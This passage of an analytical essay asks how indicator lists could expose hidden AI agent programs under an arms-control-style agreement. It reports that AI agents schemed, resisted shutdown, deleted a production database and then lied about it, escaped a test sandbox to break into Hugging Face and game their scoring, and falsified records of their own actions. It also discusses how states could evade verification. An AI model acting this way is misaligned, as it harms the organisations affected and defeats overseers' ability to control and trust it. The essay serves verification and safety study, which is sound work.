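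Hannas and colleagues tested the approach on two cities. Xiamen University had ended an artificial-brain project in 2011, and a survey of projects aiming at general AI had dropped it in 2017. Searches in 2021 found a new AI institute there, 93 papers co-written with the technology company Tencent, and a professor who described one technical problem as the key to general AI. They acknowledged that they had not found an active program to build general AI, but thought this was "likely a distinction without a difference," since the university was clearly moving in that direction. That inference may be good enough for following a country's research, but not for accusing a state of breaking an agreement, because the dispute would be about whether the program existed.

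The second city was Wuhan, and they missed it. In their count of AI papers in Chinese journals, Wuhan University ranked first in 2015 and second in 2020. A professor at another university in the city had received about $10.2 million for brain mapping. The average grant in their sample was under $120,000, and they had left this one out of their totals as an outlier. In May 2021 a large AI computing center opened in Wuhan, and a state research institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform."

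They deserve credit for publishing this failure, which is informative because nobody in Wuhan was hiding the project. The institutions had put the words "general artificial intelligence" in its name. If experienced researchers who read Chinese can overlook that, a program whose managers avoid such words should be much harder to find.

Hannas and colleagues said they aimed to determine who in China was taking what steps toward general AI, "as shown by overt expressions and other common measures." This approach suits a country whose government announced its ambitions in a public plan in 2017 and broke no agreement by pursuing them. A follow-up study, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, likewise judged China's claims from scientific papers published between 2018 and 2022, and concluded that the claims were genuine. A hidden program would produce few such papers, or papers that described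 the work as something else.

Most of the 31 general indicators would not distinguish a program to build agents from a lawful program to build tools. Both would involve larger budgets, more computing power, better algorithms and the recruitment of foreign specialists. Research on AI safety is also on the list, though a state that had honestly given up agents might do a great deal of it. The keywords are also poorly suited to finding hidden work, because they produce an alert when a word appears, and words disappear when a program goes secret.

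Two entries do concern secrecy. One is "'black' AI programs," or secret ones, but analysts would need other signs to conclude that such a program exists. The other, the "disappearance" of significant researchers or lines of research, is a real indicator with a precedent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He noticed the gap because he knew who had been publishing before. The CSET database could provide the same kind of baseline if someone regularly checked it for people who had stopped publishing. Even then, most of these people would probably have retired, changed jobs or joined companies that keep their research private.

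### A framework for loss of control

The second group applied the method to a different danger. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, want to warn of an AI system departing so far from its authorized limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. They wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, after two crisis simulations and four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers.

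They keep the Cold War distinction between indicators and indications. But the adversary in their framework is the AI system itself, and all seven indicators describe how it behaves:

- *Scheming* is secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply.
- *Manipulation* is finding and exploiting vulnerable users, or influencing operators to escape controls.
- *Deception* is systematically giving people false beliefs.
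- *Self-preservation* is resisting shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorized resource acquisition* is obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what the system is allowed.
- *Goal misgeneralization* is competently pursuing a goal that seemed right in training but turns out to be wrong in new situations.
- *Model and behavior drift* is a gradual loss of reliability or compliance over time.

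Unlike the early warning analysts, who had hardly any wars to learn from, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues could already cite observations for all seven. In tests by Palisade Research, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Outside the laboratory, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

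The framework turns such observations into a warning level from 0 to 5:

| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across several incidents in real use, or two or more indicators together |
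| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, countermeasures do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on the current level. By their definitions it was above 1 when they wrote, since they report incidents in real use, though how far above is harder to say. They describe the database deletion as isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they also count it as a case of deception, self-preservation and scheming, and it involved concealment and harm, so it has every feature of level 4 except that such incidents were not widespread. The table does not make clear how many features a level requires, so two careful offices could announce very different levels from the same incident, as two officers at Air Defense Command might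 have chosen different pegs.

They also acknowledge that AI systems might escape control in ways that aren't on the list. By level 4, the systems concerned may already be in wide use, and events could move faster than people can respond. These cautions are sensible, but the framework is still useful for its purpose of getting engineers and officials to agree in advance on what should alarm them.

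That purpose is different from finding a hidden program. Most of the evidence for the seven indicators comes from tests, activity logs and user reports. Outsiders can see some of this evidence when a company sells its system to the public, but a government hiding its agents would control all of it. If those agents did exactly as they were told, they would show none of the seven indicators, and the framework would put them at level 0 even though the government had completely broken the agreement. The framework could also flag a system that the agreement allows. One of its examples of goal misgeneralization is a chatbot that learns to agree with everything its users say because they rate it highly when it does. Such a chatbot could be a lawful tool under an agreement that banned only agents.

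The framework could still expose a hidden program by accident. If an agent in a secret laboratory exceeded its instructions and began buying computing time or breaking into accounts on the open internet, investigators would treat this as unauthorized resource acquisition and try to find out who was running the agent. If no declared developer recognized it, they would have an indication of an undeclared program. But this would usually be tactical warning at best, because the agent would already exist and be out of its owners' control.

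## What an indicator list for AI agent programs would contain

A runaway agent would reveal a hidden program only after the program had built one, so a more useful indicator list would start with the hiring, purchases, computing and tests that come earlier. Grabo drew her items from logic, the enemy's doctrine and recent crises. Compilers could do the same here by inferring some steps from what an agent is, taking others from the methods developers have described as usual, and drawing the rest from developers' conduct in 2025 and 2026.

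That conduct is imperfect evidence of how a hidden program would operate, because the companies were breaking no agreement and so had little reason to hide their work from governments. A hidden program would probably need similar materials, but it might be smaller or slower.

### How developers train agents

Conventional training teaches a language model to predict patterns in text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge but little practice in completing tasks. Developers use reinforcement learning to provide that practice. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever worked more likely. A manager at Scale AI, which helps several large developers train their models, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is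 Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

The model also needs somewhere to practice, which Barber and Denain call an environment. They interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One environment might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program, where the model must turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region and the grader compares the result with a correct table. Another might be a copy of a home-rental website, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

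The model learns by comparing better attempts at a task with worse ones, so it learns nothing if every attempt fails. Several interviewees therefore wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer who tries 2,000 tasks 64 times each must run 128,000 practice sessions, many of which will need their own fresh copy of some software. An observer might not see the tasks, but would find so many simulated computers harder to overlook.

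Reinforcement learning alone does not show that a program is building agents. OpenAI's o1 model, which began the current wave, practiced on math and coding problems whose answers a computer could check, and most math problems need no environment. The same method could produce a lawful tool that answers math questions, so an observer has to find out what the model is practicing.

Developers can also have a model imitate examples of successful work by people or a stronger model. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers who trail the leaders tend to prefer imitation, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Some programs might need no new training, because a strong general tool can be easy to turn into an agent. Few of the usual steps are therefore strictly necessary.

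### The draft list

The list below is a synthesis that no intelligence service or treaty body has approved and nobody has tested against real cases. It assumes an agreement under which states may build only tools and must declare their large AI projects and data centers. The last column applies Patton's question of whether a program has to take each step. "Common" means that programs often take the step but could do without it.

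| Group | Item | Who could observe it | Innocent explanation | Necessary or common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and publication | 1. Engineers who have trained agents join a project declared as tool work | Former colleagues, recruiters | Tools require many of the same skills | Common |
| | 2. The project hires people to write and check long computer tasks | Job applicants, contractors | It is testing a tool | Common |
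| | 3. A research group stops publishing on agents but keeps its staff and computers | Other researchers | It has obeyed the agreement and changed subject | Common |
| Training inputs | 4. The project buys or builds practice copies of office software and websites | Vendors, software makers, contractors | Testing, or training for one narrow job | Common |
| | 5. It collects thousands of tasks of many steps, with automatic scoring | Vendors, contractors | Testing | Necessary for reinforcement learning, not for imitation |
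| | 6. It buys records of how experts did long pieces of work | The firms and experts who sell them | Training a tool to give advice | Common |
| | 7. It collects large numbers of action records from another developer's agent | That developer | Research, or heavy ordinary use | Common |
| Computing use | 8. Very many short-lived simulated computers run alongside the AI chips | Data center staff, inspectors | Software testing, or a tool that runs code | Necessary for practice with software on a large scale |
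| | 9. Model outputs become actions and the results return to the model, over long runs | Inspectors with access to logs, insiders | A tool that searches in several steps | Necessary |
| | 10. The chips produce far more model output than the declared users explain | Data center staff, inspectors | Lawful training of a tool | Common |
| | 11. AI chips are missing from the declared data centers | Chipmakers, customs, intelligence services | Resale, smuggling for other work, bad records | Common |
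| Tests of long tasks | 12. Staff repeatedly score a system on work that takes a skilled person hours or days | Outside testers, insiders | Checking that a tool cannot do it | Necessary in practice |
| | 13. Staff test whether a system stays within its permissions and stops on command | Outside testers, insiders | Safety checks on a tool that runs code | Common |
| Internal use | 14. Software output rises faster than the number of staff | Customers, investors, auditors | Better tools, outside contractors | Common |
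| | 15. Software accounts may change code, spend money or send messages without a person's approval | Auditors, suppliers, insiders | Ordinary automation | Necessary once agents do real work |
| Traces outside the organization | 16. A victim reports an intrusion by an AI agent that no declared developer recognizes | Victims, security companies | Criminals using a public or stolen model | Common |
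| | 17. Evidence from an intrusion matches the accounts or computers of a declared tool project | Victims, service providers, investigators | An intruder had taken over those computers | Neither, since it depends on an accident |
| Secrecy measures | 18. An AI project no longer goes through its organization's usual safety, legal or budget reviews | Reviewers, whistleblowers | Trade secrets, lawful military work | Common |
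| | 19. The project pays extra so that a vendor will sell the same practice material to nobody else | Vendors | Keeping an advantage over competitors | Common |

Only item 9 is strictly necessary, because it is almost the definition of an agent, but it happens deep inside the project. Most of what a vendor, a job applicant or a rival researcher could see is common in agent programs but not necessary.

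### People and purchases

Anyone who wants thousands of good tasks needs people to write them. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work held the industry back. They also thought task writers needed knowledge of a field and skill at instructing models more than training in machine learning. A program might therefore employ bookkeepers, lawyers and designers as well as engineers. xAI and Anthropic have publicly advertised jobs building environments.

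These people could become witnesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six separate ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. A bookkeeper who writes tasks may not know that her work breaks an agreement, so it would be better to ask her what she did last month than whether she has seen a violation.

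Item 3 comes from logic and from Flyorov's discovery in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped. But under the agreement, honest researchers would also have reason to stop publishing on agents, because they would have stopped working on them. A group's silence therefore deserves attention only if the group stays together with the same equipment and other researchers cannot find out what it now does.

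Purchases are fairly easy to see at present. Dina (2026) reported on 7 July that investors had put money into a company that builds environments (*Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Two days later, Riley (2026) reported that a large data vendor had bought another such company (*Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

Reporters have also identified individual customers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American data companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including some environments, to Chinese AI developers, and counts at least nine sellers. It draws on sales data, earlier press reports and an anonymous source at a Chinese developer. It describes its evidence about one customer, Tencent, as only possibly indicating a sale. The investigation is good evidence that vendors can observe items 4 and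 5. But the rules allowed almost all of this trade, so the buyers had less to hide than a state breaking an agreement would have.

ChinaTalk also explains one source for item 6. Data vendors spend large sums on the code archives of ordinary companies. These archives contain old bugs and their repairs, so a developer can give a model the faulty code and check whether it finds the repair. The engineers who wrote the code may never learn of this use, but whoever sold the archive will know about the sale.

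The lack of a purchase is weaker evidence than a purchase. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing "substantially more" of this work themselves. They had normal commercial reasons, which were to avoid paying the vendors' profit margins, keep their training priorities confidential, and use their own expertise.

Item 7 would look different under an agreement. Developers now sell access to their agents, so a customer can collect examples of an agent's work. If all the parties had given up agents, the examples would have to come from older systems or from a country outside the agreement.

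### Computing use

OpenAI's technical report on a security incident, published in August 2026, describes the machinery behind item 8. The company's research environment gave each training or test run its own isolated simulated computer. Depending on the task, the agent might have a command line, a programming language, a browser and a way to install software. An inspector who found thousands of these simulated computers starting and stopping beside a cluster of AI chips would have good reason to ask what was using them. But the computers alone would not show whether the runs were for training or testing, because OpenAI used the same system for both.

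Agent training is also easy to mistake for running a public chatbot. Kourabi and Patel (2026) described developers at the beginning of the year as intent on expanding the computing they devote to reinforcement learning. According to a study that ChinaTalk cites, the model's practice attempts take up more than 70 percent of the time in this kind of training. During an attempt, the chips run the model without changing it, as they do when the public uses a chatbot. Item 10 therefore compares the amount of output with the number of users. A data center that produces as much text as a popular chatbot but has no customers is using its models for something other than public service, though that might be lawful training.

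This complicates monitoring plans that concentrate on the huge runs that first create a model. Scher and Thiergart chose those runs as their example and acknowledged that later training and ordinary use might also need attention. One method they consider promising would limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could exchange data freely inside the group but send out only enough for text answers. That would make it hard for many groups to train a large model together. It would probably do much less to stop them from generating practice attempts, because each attempt needs only a finished model and a simulated computer.

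Inspectors would learn more from the traffic itself. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that would intercept data passing between AI chips and check it against what the operator has declared, as well as power meters that would show whether the declared work accounts for all of the chips' use. To observe item 9, inspectors would probably also have to watch the connection between the chips and the simulated computers, where the model's answers are turned into actions. Many of these devices do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested. Scher and Thiergart think power use alone would probably not reveal what a determined state's chips are doing.

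Baker and colleagues' proposals cover uses of thousands of chips over several months. A program that started from a strong lawful tool and added agent training might need less computing. In that case, most of its computing would have happened earlier and openly.

Item 11 is useful because an observer can check it without understanding the work. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make the chips and many small sites can work together as one data center. If chips were missing, somebody would have failed to account for them, which might itself break the agreement, but a smuggler could want them for any kind of AI.

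### Tests, internal use and secrecy

A project cannot know whether its agent works until it has tried the agent on something long and difficult. The test may consist of ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which the group gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. If an organization ran such a test in secret, outsiders would see little evidence of it.

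Item 12 also has a strong innocent explanation, because a government that meant to keep the agreement should want to know whether its tools could act on their own. The word "repeatedly" helps distinguish the two cases, because someone building an agent would test one version after another in the hope of higher scores, while a check on a finished tool might be run once and published. A tester who saw three versions in three months, each better at finishing a day's work alone, would have something worth reporting.

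The evidence for internal use is thinner. OpenAI's report describes a model trained for persistence and for working with other copies of itself. The company never intended to release it and gave it only to a few of its own staff for research, so a list of products on sale would not have revealed it. That supports including this group of indicators, but items 14 and 15 rest mostly on reasoning. If a company's programmers do the work of twice as many people, the reason could be agents, a good tool that writes code on request, or contractors who do not appear in the headcount.

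An insider could see more, such as a software account that wrote, tested and approved a weekend's worth of changes before the team arrived on Monday. A tool that waits for questions would not have done that work. Ordinary automation can also run over a weekend, but it repeats steps that somebody wrote down beforehand.

Secrecy is a poor indicator in an industry that is already secretive. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to an environment cost about four or five times as much as shared rights, and customers pay this for commercial reasons. The only useful comparison is with the same organization's earlier habits. Another exclusive purchase means very little if the company has always bought exclusive rights. It is a real change, however, when safety reviewers who have examined every project for three years learn of one they are not allowed to see.

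### From a general phrase to a question

"Training of autonomous systems" would be a natural first entry for such a list, but it is too general for anyone to report. Compilers had the same problem with "mobilization of manpower," which they had to split into things a traveler might notice.

The first step is to ask what the training requires. One requirement is a place to practice, which gives item 4, the practice copies of office software and websites. A vendor could report these copies, but the item is too broad. A company might order a copy of an accounting program to test a tool that explains accounts, or to train a system that only does bookkeeping, which would be a kind of agent but not a general one.

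So the entry needs details that separate these cases. In a copy meant for an agent, the system clicks the buttons and fills in the forms, and the score depends on what the accounts look like afterwards. If the system only has to write an answer, the buyer may well be building a tool. General agents also need practice in many unrelated kinds of work, so a buyer who wants accounting, travel booking, legal filing and software repair deserves more attention than one who wants ten accounting programs.

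Spending is less informative. Barber and Denain cite prices of about $20,000 for a copy of a website and $200 to $2,000 for a typical task. An order of 20 website copies, plus 2,000 tasks at $1,000 each, would cost $2.4 million. The computing for an agent to practice on those tasks might cost another $4.8 million, based on an outside estimate of $2,400 per task. Vendor contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, so a $2.4 million order would not stand out today.

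Repeated orders are stronger evidence of training. Developers may discard a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time and move on to harder ones, so a buyer who returns every few weeks for harder versions of the same work is probably training a model. Buyers who only need a test can often keep using the same tasks, because changing the difficulty makes old and new scores hard to compare.

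After these additions, the office can put the item to a particular person as a set of questions. A freelance bookkeeper might receive the following:

- Since January, has anyone paid you to write tasks that a computer program must carry out by itself in a copy of accounting software?
- How long would one of these tasks take you?
- Does the score depend on the finished accounts or on a written answer?
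- Has the customer asked for harder versions?
- Do you know of people in other occupations who write tasks for the same customer?

Suppose she replies that she has written 60 tasks since early March, each about four hours' work for her. She adds that the customer has twice asked for harder ones, and that a paralegal and a travel agent are doing the same work. An analyst can enter this under March, when the work began, and then look for the paralegal.

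The reply is still only an indication, because the customer could be preparing an elaborate test. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that orders for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as frequent as orders for tests. That ratio would be a poor guide under an agreement, because most lawful customers for agent training would have left the market, while governments might be ordering more tests to check one another's tools.

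### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, a real case came close to testing items 16 and 17. Hugging Face runs a website where AI developers share models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had entered part of the company's internal systems over a weekend and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole operation. The company did not know whose system it was or which model it used, but thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated, or one that anybody could download.

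Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Some safeguards were switched off, and the test environment was supposed to have no connection to the internet. The agents got out, found access keys that users had accidentally left exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face to try to do better on the test.

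The chronology shows how the two companies' knowledge fitted together:

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 13–26 May | An internal team notices agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules | Agents use exposed access keys, and some create a repository |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a test run, which they allow to continue | |
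| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software store, and shut it down | |
| 7 July | Security tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI does not detect the intrusion | Agents break into internal systems |
| 16 July | | The company announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion has affected its data | |
| 19 July | An alert about a separate test run starts an investigation | |
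| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face access keys among files the agents had stored with another company | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of the same keys |

Besides the keys, Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI computer and the same outside account where the agents had stored their files. Any one of these might have had another explanation, but together they left little doubt about the match. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

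Hugging Face quickly recognized that its attacker was an agent, which is encouraging for an indicator list. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces part of a later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or more than 160 an hour, day and night. Hugging Face used AI to sort through its records and wrote that the work took hours instead of days. It had to run a freely available model on its own machines because the commercial models it tried first refused to handle the attack data. A hospital or a small manufacturer would probably have noticed the break-in but not recognized that an agent was responsible.

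Hugging Face could tell that an agent was responsible for the breach, but not who owned it. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still report only that an agent was responsible. If Hugging Face had known whose computer name was in its records, it might have identified OpenAI without help, and the police could have asked the outside company about the storage account. Instead, OpenAI was identified because it searched its own files and contacted Hugging Face. An organization running a forbidden program would have had good reason not to come forward.

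OpenAI's discovery also involved some luck, because the alert of 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and that activity had played no part in the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what the agents' messages to one another meant, although an internal team had noticed such messages in May. OpenAI owned the agents and had full access to its own records, so an outside watch center would have found it even harder to connect these signs.

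Outsiders also had a chance to notice agents in May. Agents used exposed keys on Hugging Face's website on May 13 and again on May 26, when they created a repository. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May 26 activity with the July intrusion. Hugging Face described the July intrusion as unlike anything it had handled before, so it had apparently not recognized the May visits as the work of agents, which look much like other visitors when they use valid keys.

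The purpose of the intrusion was hard to establish, even with exceptional access to the agents' records. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automatic scoring worked. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 records of what agents did and reasoned, and more than 70,000 of their messages and files. Hugging Face had none of the agents' reasoning when it reported the matter to law enforcement. An analyst with only the victim's evidence could easily have mistaken a badly contained test for a hostile operation by a foreign state.

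METR's figures also suggest that outside traces might reveal only a small part of a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700, at most a few percent of the total, joined the attack on Hugging Face. All of the agents needed computers to run on, so someone inside the data center could have seen far more of the activity than any victim.

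Those records also call for some caution. Three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. In about 7 percent of the records METR examined, agents had falsified some entries about their own actions, always on a small scale. To observe item 9, inspectors would therefore need records that the agents could not alter.

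The case does not show that outside traces would expose a secret program. OpenAI sold agents and wrote about them openly, so the intrusion revealed an accident in a publicly known program. The agents had also been running without the protections that OpenAI uses in its products, and the model mainly responsible had been specially trained to be persistent. A hidden program with more cautious agents might never produce such an incident, and if its agents did escape, the people running it might deny it.

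If agents escape often, each new incident also becomes less distinctive. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In November, Epoch AI listed its own report of agents that had tried to exploit flaws in its website during another organization's safety evaluation. Those agents did not belong to a criminal or a secret program. An office that received a report under item 16 would first have to ask every declared developer and every outside tester whether the agents were theirs, and it would need a way to check the answers.

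## Which weaknesses of the method carry over to AI

An office that asked every declared developer about a stray agent, and matched it to none of them, would still be several steps from a useful warning. The case for finding hidden agent programs with an indicator list rests on five premises:

1. A hidden program must take certain steps.
2. The steps leave traces.
3. The traces differ from those of lawful work.
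4. Someone puts the traces together in time.
5. The recipient of the warning acts on it.

The method works only when all five conditions hold. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The Cold War cases failed at different points. Nobody in the West heard of the troops who sailed from Kaliningrad for Cuba. India's preparations in 1998 looked much like the routine of earlier years. In 1973 analysts had the reports but explained them away, and in August 1968 Johnson was warned but explained the warning away.

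### Could a state skip the steps?

Patton could reasonably ask what the Soviets had to do before they were ready to fight, because an army cannot fire ammunition it does not have. Much of the work that goes into a good agent is more like an army's training, without which soldiers can still fight, but badly.

In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT, a program that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent without retraining it. It ran the model in the kind of loop that Bengio and colleagues describe, feeding the result of each step into the next prompt. The agents repeated themselves, lost track of what they had done, and seldom finished a long task.

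Developers have since spent heavily on practice environments and expert-written tasks, which is good evidence that a simple loop was not enough for them. But they were competing to sell the best agent, and a state might settle for a useful one. An agreement that allowed tools would also allow tools that give better answers about planning, programming and the tools' own mistakes, and those improvements make a better agent when someone puts the tool in a loop. Nobody knows how much forbidden training would remain after five more years of lawful progress, but it would probably be less than now.

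Warning time would then be shorter too. A state with excellent tools and plenty of chips would resemble the always-ready nuclear forces that worried Lev Shapkin of the KGB. It might finish turning a tool into an agent before analysts had any indication that it had started.

The premise still holds for a few steps on the draft list, such as turning a model's answers into actions, but outsiders can rarely observe those steps.

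The parties to an agreement could also make the conversion harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, inside one data center and monitoring it closely. Monitors could look for long chains of questions in which each question includes the result of the previous answer. Scher and Thiergart also discuss designing models to refuse to help violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought a few years of work would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government that controls a model could probably also train the refusal out of it. Guarding the data center is more reliable, but it requires inspectors, and indicator lists were meant to work without the other side's help.

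The list would also go out of date. Patton could not write a satisfactory list for missiles, and AI developers' methods change faster than Soviet doctrine did. Scale AI's shift toward reinforcement learning took about six months. If one item in six stopped describing how agent programs operate every six months, only about half of the list would still apply after two years. If the parties needed a year to agree on a revision, nearly a third of it would be obsolete when they approved it. Items about current methods, such as buying practice copies of websites, would probably go first. Items about missing chips or about outputs becoming actions would last longer.

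An agreement would make this problem worse. Cold War analysts could watch the Soviet army's exercises every year and correct their lists. If every lawful developer stopped building agents, the analysts compiling a list for AI would lose their main source of knowledge about how people build them, and the list would continue to describe the methods in use when the agreement took effect. A small licensed group could keep building agents under inspection to keep the list current, but this would also preserve the skill that the agreement forbids.

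### What outsiders can detect

The most direct evidence about traces comes from studies of how governments might verify an AI agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods, five of which need little or no access to the suspected country. It calls these five "national technical means," a term from arms control.

Satellites can photograph a large data center's cooling equipment and measure the heat its chips give off. The electricity that reaches a site gives a rough estimate of how much computing the site does. Customs records might show a region importing far more AI chips than its declared sites need, and banks could report unusual payments for such chips. Another method is to encourage insiders to talk.

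Wasil and colleagues think these methods could plausibly reveal large-scale AI infrastructure and odd patterns in power use, imports and payments. They doubt the methods would work as well if a state disguised a data center as another kind of large energy user, or spread its chips over many small sites. They propose combining methods so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. This helps if the methods have different weaknesses, but a state that scattered its chips would make both satellite photographs and power measurements less useful, and perhaps bank reports too, since each purchase would be smaller.

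Scher and Thiergart also worry that several scattered groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of national intelligence as "unclear" and treat satellite images as a supplement to better methods. All three studies suggest that governments can detect buildings, electricity and chips more easily than what the chips are doing. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies draw on one another and no state has yet tried to hide an AI program from the methods they describe.

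A bigger difficulty is that the studies focus on detecting unauthorized data centers and forbidden training runs, usually very large ones. A state that may lawfully build powerful tools already has large data centers, so it can put an agent project inside one. Suppose a declared site has 10,000 chips, 60 to 80 percent of them are normally busy, and a secret project uses 300. The building, the imports and the electricity bill would all match what the state had declared. Wasil and colleagues recognize that governments would need inspections, and probably chips that log their own activity, to find forbidden training in a known data center.

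The hardware a program needs may also shrink. Scher and Thiergart count progress in algorithms among the main obstacles to verification, because better algorithms get the same result from less computing. If, for illustration, the requirement halved every year, a job that now takes 8,000 chips for three months would, three years from now, take 1,000 chips for the same length of time. If this continued, a program would at some point need fewer than the thousands of chips for which Baker and colleagues designed their checks.

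Renting makes the chip count less reliable too. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the US Commerce Department has added restrictions on access to advanced chips through overseas data centers, because Chinese organizations could rent computing there without buying the chips. No customs office in the renter's country would record the rental, but the data center's owner would have a contract and usage records, which are a new source of evidence.

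People may be the most useful source, as they were for much of Cold War intelligence. If each person who knows about a program has a 1 percent chance per year of telling an outsider, and they decide independently, the chance that somebody talks within a year is 40 percent for a group of 50 and above 99 percent for a group of 500. Wasil and colleagues therefore list keeping the organization small as one way to defeat whistleblower programs. An agent program has an unusual advantage in staying small, because agents that worked well could take over some of the staff's tasks, and fewer people would then need to know about the program.

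Wasil and colleagues cite an American program that pays people who report securities violations. Three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million in 2016, and the whistleblowers later received $83 million. But they had their government's support, whereas an engineer who reported her own government's secret program might go to prison, and her government might prevent her from contacting anyone. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, which would help but again requires the suspected state to let the inspectors in.

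### Two hundred organizations

Suppose that 200 organizations have the staff and chips to build general agents, and that 2 of them are doing so in secret. Analysts using the indicator list flag 80 percent of the guilty organizations, or 1.6 on average, and 5 percent of the 198 innocent ones, or about 10. About 14 percent of the flagged organizations are then guilty. If analysts flag 30 percent of the innocent organizations instead, or about 59, that share falls below 3 percent.

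The higher false-alarm rate seems more realistic, at least before anyone has asked follow-up questions. Lawful work on tools is an innocent explanation for most items on the draft list, and an agreement to stop at tools would push money and talent into that work. An organization could match five items just by testing its tools thoroughly. It might hire people to write long tasks, buy practice copies of software, score thousands of attempts automatically, run simulated computers beside its chips, and check repeatedly whether the tool could do a day's work alone.

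The result also depends on how many organizations are hiding programs, which nobody knows. If 20 of the 200 were, a list with the same rates (flagging 80 percent of guilty organizations and 5 percent of innocent ones) would flag 16 guilty organizations and 9 innocent ones, so 64 percent of the flagged organizations would be guilty. Cold War analysts did not know the base rate of attacks precisely either, but they could count earlier crises. Two people who accept the same list and the same reports could still reasonably disagree about how likely a flagged organization is to be guilty, because they disagree about how common cheating is.

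A 14 percent chance of guilt is high enough to decide whom to inspect, though far too low for an accusation. If inspectors visited the 11 or 12 flagged organizations and always recognized a program, they would find 1.6 of the 2 programs on average. If they visited 12 organizations at random, they would find 0.12. Even at the higher false-alarm rate, they would need about 61 visits instead of 200. An inspection is also much cheaper than the mobilization that a military warning might require, so governments can tolerate more false alarms.

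A second check would improve the odds further. If it was as accurate as the list at the lower false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the list's, about 72 percent of the organizations flagged by both checks would be guilty. Requiring both flags would still miss about a third of the real programs. Independence would be hard to achieve with a second list, since an organization that matched the first because it tested tools would probably match the second for the same reason. Interviewing the organization's task writers or examining its computer logs would be a better second check than adding more items of the same kind.

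Analysts also have to keep watching, so false alarms accumulate. If they repeated the exercise every quarter with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and the errors fell at random each time, they would flag about a third of the innocent organizations at least once in two years. If the errors kept falling on the same organizations, inspectors could learn to recognize them. But an organization that had been cleared several times would then be a good place to start a program, because inspectors would expect any new alarm there to be false.

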